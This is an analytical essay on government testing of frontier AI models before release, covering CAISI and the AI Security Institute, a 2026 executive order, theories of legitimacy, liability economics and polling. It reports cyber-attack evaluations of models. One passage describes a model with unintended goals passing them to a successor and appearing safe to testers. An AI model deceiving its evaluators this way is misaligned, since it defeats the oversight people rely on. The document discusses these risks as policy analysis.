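# The legitimacy and mandate of government testing of AI models before release

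## How governments came to test AI models before release

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. The two main public bodies that do it are the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of their testing depends on developers' permission. Congress has not specified by statute which agency may test a model, for which dangers, or what should follow a bad result. In the United States, the testers' mandate (their task, their powers and the limits on both) is therefore largely unwritten. Their legitimacy, meaning their right to decide rather than their power to do so, is open to dispute.

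The models at issue are frontier models, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models in use. A general-purpose model that writes good software can usually also find security holes in other people's software, even if its developer did not set out to build that skill. A developer releases a model by making it available to anyone outside the company, whether to a dozen chosen firms or to the whole public. Much of the confusion about current US policy comes from failing to distinguish between these two kinds of release.

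### What testers do with early access

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards institute that houses the unit. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testing with them in place shows how well the refusals hold, while testing without them shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Specialists from other agencies take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. Developers get feedback that they may use to improve their products, and the government learns what upcoming models can do.

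For example, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test on a model that the US developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level exercises, which no model had completed before April 2025. The second kind was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

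The institute would not say from these results whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed a second simulation, of industrial control equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so the failure showed little about its skill with the industrial ones. Its scores were still rising at the largest computing budget the testers allowed, so the result depends partly on how much computing a tester provides. But by May a newer version of Mythos had cleared all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The article also reports the institute's estimates of how fast AI hacking ability doubles, which were every eight months as of November 2025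 and every 4.7 months as of February 2026, and says that two models have since beaten even the faster trend.

These tests can show that a model succeeds at a task three times in ten, but they don't determine whether that is too often or who should decide.

### Four arrangements

A government can have four relationships with a developer that is about to release a model, depending on whether the developer may refuse to take part in testing and whether the government may stop the release.

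Under **access by agreement**, the developer voluntarily gives testers access to the model on terms the two sides negotiate. Under **a duty to notify or submit**, the law requires the developer only to hand something over, such as notice of a training run, its own test results, or perhaps the model itself. Under **compulsory evaluation without a veto**, officials run their own tests and the developer must cooperate until they finish, but it may then release the model whatever the results. Under **an approval regime**, also called licensing or preclearance, the developer may not release the model until an authority permits it.

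| Arrangement | May the developer refuse? | May the government stop the release? | US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by agreement | Yes | No | CAISI's testing agreements |
| Duty to notify or submit | No | No | The reporting duty in the 2023 executive order |
| Compulsory evaluation without a veto | No | No, though it may delay it | None in force for frontier models |
| Approval regime | No | Yes | New drugs, through the Food and Drug Administration |

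State power increases from the top of the table to the bottom, at least on paper. But an agreement that a company is afraid to decline may put more pressure on it than a reporting duty that nobody enforces, a concern that recurs throughout the American debate.

### The United States from 2023 to early 2026

The US began by requiring developers to report to the government. In the Biden administration's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order issued on 30 October, the president told the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control. The definition applied even if the developer had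 added safeguards. The president invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial capacity for national defence, as legal authority.

Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis, their training activities and the security around them; who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the weights were protected; and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Secretary wrote a better definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These thresholds measure computing effort, so a company can work out before training whether it is covered, but they don't directly measure what the model can do.

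The order's reporting provision required companies to report the results of their own red-team tests. It did not give officials a right to test a model themselves or to hold up its release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the order as having "asked" developers to evaluate and report, which is too weak, since its operative words are "shall require".

The government also began testing models itself. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute following the 2023 order, and the institute launched in February 2024, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety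 Research*. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding and so did not legally bind the company, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through Executive Order 14148; the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records the revocation. The reporting duty went with it. The testing agreements did not. The administration kept the institute, renamed it CAISI, and renegotiated the agreements to fit its own priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. (Since several accounts treat the agreements as a product of 2026, it is worth adding that MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* also places the first two in August 2024.)

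By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had still not released. NIST includes assessments made after release in that total, so it is not the number of models tested in advance. It is still a substantial record for a body that cannot compel developers to take part. But relying on their consent has weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for informing the public about the tests. A secretary of commerce could also change the agreements' purpose by renegotiating them, without asking Congress.

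### Mythos and the turn in policy

A single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, moved the White House from tolerating this arrangement to wanting a larger one. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, which suggests that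 any developer's models will gain it once they are good enough at programming.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic reported that more than 99% of the flaws remained unpatched and that it could not responsibly describe them. This made the British institute's results valuable, since they agreed with Anthropic's and came from a tester with no product to sell.

Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic gave it to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that defenders could repair their systems first. It was also in discussions with US officials. The plan was defensible and perhaps good, but a private company chose who would temporarily hold one of the most powerful hacking tools in existence, and no law gave any public body a part in the choice. One company's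 restraint also could not contain this hacking ability for long. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it by early May.

The administration had come to office opposed to this kind of oversight. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in early 2025 that the future would not belong to "hand-wringing about safety". Now the White House was briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for an executive order, and officials disagreed about how far to go. One option was a formal government review of new models, but some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access without the power to block a release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, described the most ambitious version on 6 May, when he said that models should reach the public once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to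 Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Taken literally, his remark describes an approval regime, which no draft that has since come to light contains.

### The draft that Trump would not sign

The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to the signing of an executive order on AI on Thursday 21 May. It called the ceremony off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reconstructs the episode, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full draft of the order.

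Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," and added that the executive order might get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, the president's former AI czar and still an adviser, spoke to Trump in the final day before the decision, as did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that review would slow them down, and that a voluntary system would eventually become compulsory. Gizmodo relays a different explanation from Politico, that too few chief executives could attend the photo opportunity. These accounts could all be true, and all of them rely heavily on unnamed sources.

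Trump had called the order a "blocker". Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* contrasts that description with the leaked text, which would not have required companies to submit anything. Developers could have chosen to give the government access for up to 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, thought this was about as modest as a government intervention could be. They concluded that if even this was too much, the objection was to the government having any settled role at all.

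They granted that the draft had drawbacks. Ninety days is a long time in this industry, and a company that took part would release its models later than one that did not. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, observed that developers had recently released six models within three months, and it is unclear whether CAISI could have kept up. Officials could also have used their say in choosing early recipients to favour some firms over others. One industry source, speaking to Axios, questioned why the Treasury had a leading role in software security and whether a developer could still share a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

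Frazier and Rozenshtein replied that killing the order would not keep the government out. Officials would keep seeking access through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case, until an incident prompted a rushed and heavier response. This seems the better argument, but it doesn't refute Sacks's point, because an established voluntary procedure could still be followed by a compulsory one, which some of the president's own supporters wanted. Days before the ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him to make testing mandatory.

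Trump signed a revised version in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences from the May draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the chain of consultation, above the director of NIST. A comparison of the two texts confirms this and shows that the other changes only affect wording. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vance, said that Sacks had won the battle over delay and "lost the war".

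### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The official text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns the government's own computer networks. Section 3 covers testing, in an opening instruction and three clauses.

The order's first instruction gave three cabinet members 60 days, until 1 August, to do the work. They were the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had to consult several others, including the Secretary of Commerce through NIST. The order does not name CAISI, which had carried out the government's evaluations up to that point.

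Clause (a) requires the three secretaries to develop and maintain a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see how its model was judged. The clause then reads, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. Strictly, "such a determination" refers to setting the threshold, but BGR takes it to mean that the director has the final say on whether a model is covered. In practice there may be no difference, since the person who controls a secret threshold is well placed to say which models have crossed it. On either reading, the head of an intelligence agency makes the decision. Under the 2023 order, by contrast,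 a company could compare its training run with a published number.

Under clause (b), the secretaries must design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. Developers could also give the government access to a covered model, subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Finally, they could work with the government to select the trusted partners, which are organisations that receive a covered model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

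The 30-day period belongs to the second of these options, and press reports have often described it wrongly. Fortune (2026), carrying an Associated Press story, described a framework for vetting models for up to a month "before their public release". In fact, developers may offer the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". If a developer intends to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The public might get it a week after the banks do, months later, or never, because the order contains no rule about that interval. The total delay before a public launch could therefore be much longer than a month, and a developer that plans no partner release has no obvious date from which to count the 30 days. The sequence resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April,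 except that the government gets access first and has a say in who gets it next.

The testers also have at most thirty days. No provision lets them hold a model back if they have not finished, and none attaches any consequence to a bad result. The Congressional Research Service notes that because testing is voluntary, a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria may turn out too narrow, and the time may be too short to find what matters. It also warns that federal systems would hold sensitive details about many companies' models, which would make those systems a target.

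Clause (c), the disclaimer, is unchanged from the May draft. Under it, nothing in the section may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing AI models. On its face, the order sets up access by agreement, the weakest of the four arrangements. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client alert, likewise calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much machinery it creates. The firm also calls it the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with the agreements CAISI had announced four weeks earlier.

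The disclaimer protects developers less than it appears to. It is a rule for reading section 3 and does not limit agencies' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Later in June, the administration used export law to make Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no enforceable right against the government, so a developer that came to feel the 30 days were compulsory could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer alone.

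Much therefore depends on the framework the secretaries had to design. They finished it in August, but the administration has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

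## What gives a government the right to judge a model before release

If the administration published its framework, developers would learn which rules officials apply to them, but not what gives officials the right to apply any rules. Even if an agency has a lawful order, skilled staff and test results, a developer or citizen may ask why the agency's judgement should override the company's. Political theorists have answered in several ways, and they do not all mean the same thing by legitimacy.

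### Legitimacy as belief and as right

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe. A government is legitimate to the extent that its people think they ought to obey it, whether out of custom, devotion to a leader, or respect for properly made rules. A sociologist can measure this without judging whether they are right. CAISI has legitimacy in Weber's sense if Anthropic and OpenAI show it their models because they think the government has a right to see them. If they do it because they want the feedback or are afraid to refuse, CAISI has only their cooperation. The signed agreements would look the same in both cases, so they are weak evidence of legitimacy even in Weber's sense.

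A tester has rightful authority over a release when there are good reasons for the tester, rather than the developer or some other body, to make the decision, and for the developer to comply even when it thinks the decision is mistaken. This is a demanding standard. If the tester only gives advice, there need only be good reasons for the developer to listen.

Legality, mandate and capacity are also distinct. A government action can be legal even if the legislators who wrote the law never considered it. The 2023 reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Even if the Biden administration read the act correctly and the duty was legal, Congress had not given it a mandate by deciding that AI developers should report to the government. Capacity is the ability to carry out a mandate. CAISI has considerable capacity but almost no statutory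 mandate. A future regulator could easily be given a mandate without the staff or expertise to carry it out.

### Where the right could come from

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about the European Union, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the governed having a say, chiefly through elections. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems that people share and cannot solve alone. An expert tester that catches dangerous models can claim output legitimacy even if nobody voted for it. But secrecy makes this claim hard to check. When tests are classified and developers repair flaws quietly, the public cannot tell whether the testers found a flaw or missed it.

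Vivien Schmidt added a third source, "throughput" legitimacy, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). It depends on whether officials, between the vote and the result, work effectively and openly, consult the people affected, and answer for what they do. Schmidt did not think a good process could make up for a missing vote or a bad result, but a corrupt or biased process can discredit both the vote and the result.

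The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone normally has authority over you if following their directives would help you do what you already have reason to do better than relying on your own judgement would. A developer already has reason not to sell a tool that lets strangers shut down hospitals. If government testers recognise such tools more reliably than the developer does, the developer does better by deferring to them. This authority covers only the subjects on which the testers have better judgement. The NSA probably knows more than Anthropic about foreign hackers, but that gives it no standing to judge the model's medical advice.

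The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to command. You might save more for retirement by obeying a financial expert, but that does not entitle the expert to demand your obedience. The objection seems right, and it explains why expertise alone can support advice much more easily than a veto over a model's release.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere with them at will, without having to consider their interests. This is true even if the interference never happens, so the slave of a kind master is still unfree. An official who could hold back any model for any reason would have this arbitrary power over developers, even after approving every model so far. But developers can hold the same kind of power over others. Anthropic may have chosen well when it decided who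 would get Mythos Preview first, but the people who depended on the flawed software had no way to contest its choices. Leaving the decision to the company would therefore not remove arbitrary power.

### Five tests and three imaginary testers

Taken together, these theories suggest five tests of a government tester's legitimacy:

1. Legal authorisation: a valid law gives the tester the power it uses.
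2. Democratic authorisation: elected representatives chose this kind of testing, for these dangers, and can end it.
3. Competence: the tester recognises dangerous models more reliably than the developer would alone.
4. Independence: neither the developer nor a politician with a stake in the result can steer the findings.
5. Fair and accountable procedure: the tester applies criteria that developers know in advance, gives reasons, keeps to deadlines, and answers to someone who can correct its mistakes.

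How strictly to apply the five tests depends on how much power the tester has. When access is by agreement, the developer's permission can largely substitute for legal authorisation, but needing that permission creates a problem for the tester's independence. Private evaluators also rely on companies for access, and one interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said "you have to stay on their good side." A government tester that companies can turn away has the same reason to stay on good terms with them. An approval regime has to pass all five tests, because the developer cannot opt out.

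Suppose Congress creates a Model Safety Board, with hearings, appeals and members whom the president cannot dismiss at will. Its staff cannot run a serious test, so they read developers' summaries and approve nearly everything. The board is lawful and has democratic backing. On Raz's account it still has no claim to deference, since a developer that followed its advice would do no better than one that ignored it. It may also do harm, because the public will assume that the models it approves have been properly tested.

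The opposite case would be a group of the government's best hackers who test every new model on their own initiative and call developers to tell them to wait. Even if they were right every time, they would have no right to block a release, because nobody gave them the job and a company they treated badly would have nobody to complain to. They would still make excellent advisers. CAISI is similarly skilled and also lacks a statute, but it asks permission and does not order anyone to wait.

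The last case is a president who wins an election by promising to stop dangerous AI, after which Congress passes a law letting the president hold back any model for any reason. Voters and legislators have both authorised this, and the president can hire good testers. The arrangement still fails on independence and procedure. The president could hold up one company's model until the company changed what it tells users about the president, and the law's popularity would not protect the company.

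The hackers' lack of official authority is probably the easiest defect to fix, because a legislature can give an expert body that authority with a single vote. A board that cannot test models may need years to learn how.

### The argument for review before release

So far none of this shows that governments should review models at all. The usual argument that they should has four premises:

1. Releasing a frontier model puts risk on people who have not agreed to it.
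2. The developer has private information about the model and an interest in shipping it.
3. Remedies after the harm are inadequate.
4. A reviewer can improve the decision.

If these hold, and the improvement is worth more than the delay and expense, the government has good reason to arrange a review before release. It does not follow that the reviewer needs a veto.

The first premise, that a model can put people at risk without their consent, is hard to deny. A bank's customers, for example, have no contract with the company whose model finds a security flaw in the bank's software. But drivers also put pedestrians at risk without their consent, and most countries do not inspect each journey in advance. The argument for testing models before release therefore depends more on the size of the possible harm than on the lack of consent.

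The second premise supports review only in some cases. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) gives the standard economic account of when to control a risk by regulating it in advance and when to let victims sue afterwards. The choice depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. If the company knows more than the regulator, that is ordinarily a reason to prefer liability, because the company is better placed to choose the right precaution. Private information supports review only when the company has too little incentive to use what it knows, or when the review itself transfers the information to the government, as testing can at least partly do.

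### Why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough

Whether the company has enough incentive depends on the third premise. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $0.5 billion precaution would remove the risk. Society would benefit from the precaution, because it prevents an expected harm of $1 billion (1% of $100 billion). But the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $0.1 billion (1% of $10 billion). Liability alone therefore does not induce it to spend the $0.5 billion. Economists call such a company judgment proof, and Shavell (1986) modelled this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

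The example also shows the argument's limits. With these numbers, the precaution pays for itself once the developer has more than $50 billion to lose. Google and Microsoft have far more than that, so they are not judgment proof for a harm of this size, though a start-up might be. They could still avoid liability. If attackers used a model to shut down a power grid, victims might never learn which model it was or persuade a court that its developer was at fault. A company that could pay the whole $100 billion would still skip the precaution if it put the chance of being liable below one half. And for some harms, such as mass death, no payment afterwards is a remedy.

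Critics of review say that liability and existing law are enough. In a May 2026 newsletter article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the American approach to computing as "ex-post and responsive." Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, compares models to publications, which American law generally punishes after the fact rather than licensing in advance.

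The economic argument for relying on negligence law instead of testing before release is good for everyday risks but weaker for frontier AI. Shavell (2012) showed that negligence law is cheaper to enforce because courts examine a company's conduct only if harm occurs. If a hundred companies each run a 1% risk of causing harm, courts can expect to investigate one of them, while a regulator has to inspect all hundred. The saving is small for frontier AI because only a handful of developers need inspecting, and a single accident could cost more than decades of inspections.

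A government can test models before release and also hold developers liable for harm. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither regulation nor liability reduces risk by the right amount on its own, since regulators lack perfect information and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause. Using both is generally better. A developer could pass a government test and still owe damages if its model hurt someone, which would give it a reason to look for dangers that the testers had missed.

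### Does review add safety or only delay?

Other critics accept that lawsuits are imperfect but reject the fourth premise. Neil Chilson told the same newsletter that pre-approval would create "a false sense of security", because laboratory testing can reveal only so much about a technology that people will use in countless settings. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, also warned against relaxing after release. Castro adds that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review an aircraft's safety, while AI companies develop new models in months. He also argues that officials could use a veto against companies they disliked, and that Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's frontier models. Meanwhile, anyone could download comparable models from abroad.

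Some of this is right, and the earlier example shows how much depends on the reviewer's skill. Suppose ten models come up for review and only two carry the $1 billion expected harm. A reviewer who identifies those two and demands the $0.5 billion precaution only for them imposes $1 billion in costs to prevent $2 billion of harm. A reviewer who cannot tell the models apart and demands the precaution for all ten imposes $5 billion in costs to prevent the same harm, which is worse than no review even before counting the delay.

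But Chilson and Castro both support government testing by agreement. Chilson supports it because companies do not always know what the government knows about its adversaries and its own systems, which is also a reason to think a reviewer can improve the decision. Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money. They object to a compulsory veto, and the comparison with aircraft has little bearing on a 30-day voluntary window. Political misuse is a real danger, but it is a reason to insist on independence and fair procedure, which a system of informal pressure lacks too.

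Castro's point about foreign models limits how long a review can usefully last. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview about a month after Anthropic announced it, and other developers will presumably catch up too. A month's head start is worth having if defenders use it to repair their software, but it does not justify holding a model for a year.

### Dangers that arise before release

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in the Encode article that many of the worst risks come from companies using their own models internally, and that extra barriers to release "would do nothing to solve that problem." They would also lengthen the period in which companies have advanced models that the public and independent experts cannot examine.

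The timing supports Toner. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that developers use their best models internally for weeks or months before public release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, adds in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that thieves could steal the weights of an unreleased model from a company's servers. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents METR investigated the following month were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late.

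AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* takes the objection furthest. A company first uses a new model internally, where it may help build its successor. If the model has unintended goals, it could pass them on to the successor before any release test. By the time outsiders test the successor, it may be clever enough to appear safe. Delaying public release doesn't prevent this, and it widens the gap between what companies have and what everyone else understands. The post therefore tentatively recommends against delaying release unless developers also slow development and internal use.

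This argument is persuasive about models pursuing goals of their own, but much less so about misuse. A criminal who wants to use Mythos Preview to break into a hospital's systems needs access to it, which release provides. The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but its author would still have released Mythos soon after training, on the grounds that models at that level pose little risk of global catastrophe. That is too high a standard for delaying a release. Nearly all the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it, and a large wave of attacks, even one far short of global catastrophe, would be reason enough to wait a few weeks. METR also accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms.

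The objection does show that release is a poor time to begin testing. Giving officials early access reduces the secrecy that worries Toner, because someone outside the company then knows what it has. Toner preferred this advisory role to a veto, and said it would obviously have been better if the government's cybersecurity agency had had early access to Mythos and helped coordinate the country's defences. A statute could go further and require testing once a company uses a model internally.

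### What the public wants

Americans favour government testing by wide margins, though the margins depend on the question. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. One question described the government's work with companies "to let government experts test the most advanced AI models before release" and mentioned cyberattacks and biological and nuclear weapons. It included the argument that testing could catch serious risks early and the counterargument that it could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American AI. A week later, Verasight asked 1,690 adults about independent review and about who should win a disagreement over safety (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

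| Question | In favour | Against | Not sure | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government safety testing, after arguments on both sides | 59% | 23% | 18% | AI Policy Institute |
| Formal safety review before release, after arguments on both sides | 65% | 19% | 15% | AI Policy Institute |
| Required review, rather than voluntary | 65% | 22% | 14% | AI Policy Institute |
| Formal review similar to that for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | AI Policy Institute |
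| Independent third-party review before deployment | 89% | 11% | None reported | Verasight |
| Government, rather than companies, has the final say in safety disputes | 49% | 16% | 35% | Verasight |

The AI Policy Institute recruited its poll respondents from web panels that people choose to join and weighted the answers to resemble the electorate. Verasight mixed random recruitment by post and text message with online targeting. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability-based panel, the best sampling method of the three, and found that 68% of 1,320 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. The survey included no questions about testing, however.

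Verasight also found that 80% would let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk", but that question treats the risk as already established. When the pollster asked who should prevail if the government and a company disagree, support for the government fell to 49%, and a third of respondents were unsure. This question comes closest to asking about legitimacy, and its result is the least decisive. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

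Most people still seem to support testing after hearing the case against it. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults who were first briefed on both sides. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, yet 79% still wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use. The question concerned programs that make decisions about matters such as hiring and health care, so the result is only indirect evidence of support for testing frontier models.

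Polls later in the year found similar views. In late September, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how respondents would rank that goal against safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told another pollster it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

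A legislator who wants to make testing compulsory can fairly cite these numbers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that about two thirds of both Democrats and Republicans would authorise the federal AI testing office. But survey respondents cannot give an agency power. That is up to elected officials, who have to settle questions such as how long a test may last and what a developer can do about a wrong result, and whom voters can remove if they choose badly. These officials may go against the polls. The day before Quinnipiac published its results, Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves, with voluntary outside assessments in place of new federal rules.

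Many of the same citizens doubt that the government would do the job well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lack faith in its ability to regulate AI properly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans by February 2026. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 65% of Republicans supported government testing, compared with 56% of Democrats. Some Republicans may support testing because a Republican administration would currently run it, and their support could shift when that administration leaves office.

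## Legal authority in the United States without a new statute

A president can order a company to submit to testing only if an act of Congress or the Constitution gives him or her the authority. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out the scale that lawyers still use. A president's power is strongest when Congress has given permission, weaker when Congress has taken no position, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

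The Constitution gives the president command of the armed forces and a leading role in foreign affairs. Neither power clearly covers sales between American companies. Officials who want to compel testing or block a model's release therefore need a statute, and Congress wrote all the available ones for other purposes.

### What the older statutes allow

CAISI is part of NIST, whose governing statute lets it do research, develop measurement methods and help industry write voluntary standards. Testing a model that a developer has handed over falls well within those tasks. But the statute gives NIST no power to demand a model or forbid its release.

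In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in early May that the government could manage without such a power. Under their plan, developers would give CAISI two or three weeks with a new model before general release. If CAISI found a serious danger, the federal cybersecurity agency could use an existing response fund to help companies and local governments check and repair their systems. The agency would first have to conclude that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, and Ball and Frazier thought the mass release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. The plan is lawful because it is voluntary, and a developer that declined would risk only bad publicity.

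The Defense Production Act, on which the Biden administration based its 2023 reporting duty, allows some compulsion. Under Title I, the president can make a company accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. Such a contract might give the government access to a new model before other customers, but it wouldn't obviously stop the company from serving them afterwards. Title III offers loan guarantees and grants to encourage production, so it gives officials no way to restrain a developer. Title VII contains various administrative powers, including the power to gather information from firms by means such as inspecting their records and property.

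Title VII is the natural basis for a reporting duty, but Ball and Frazier doubt that it lets the government make a company hand over a model. They argue that Congress meant it for surveys of the country's industrial base, such as a search for weak points in supply chains. They may be too strict. If officials can inspect a factory's equipment, they can arguably run a model to see what it does. But even on this generous reading, Title VII only lets officials gather information. It might support a duty to submit a model, or perhaps compulsory evaluation, but it could not support an approval regime.

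The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or prohibit many kinds of transaction involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes largely from abroad. American sanctions on Russia are based on this act and already cover some cloud services, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A president could try to use the act to cut off foreign users of an American model.

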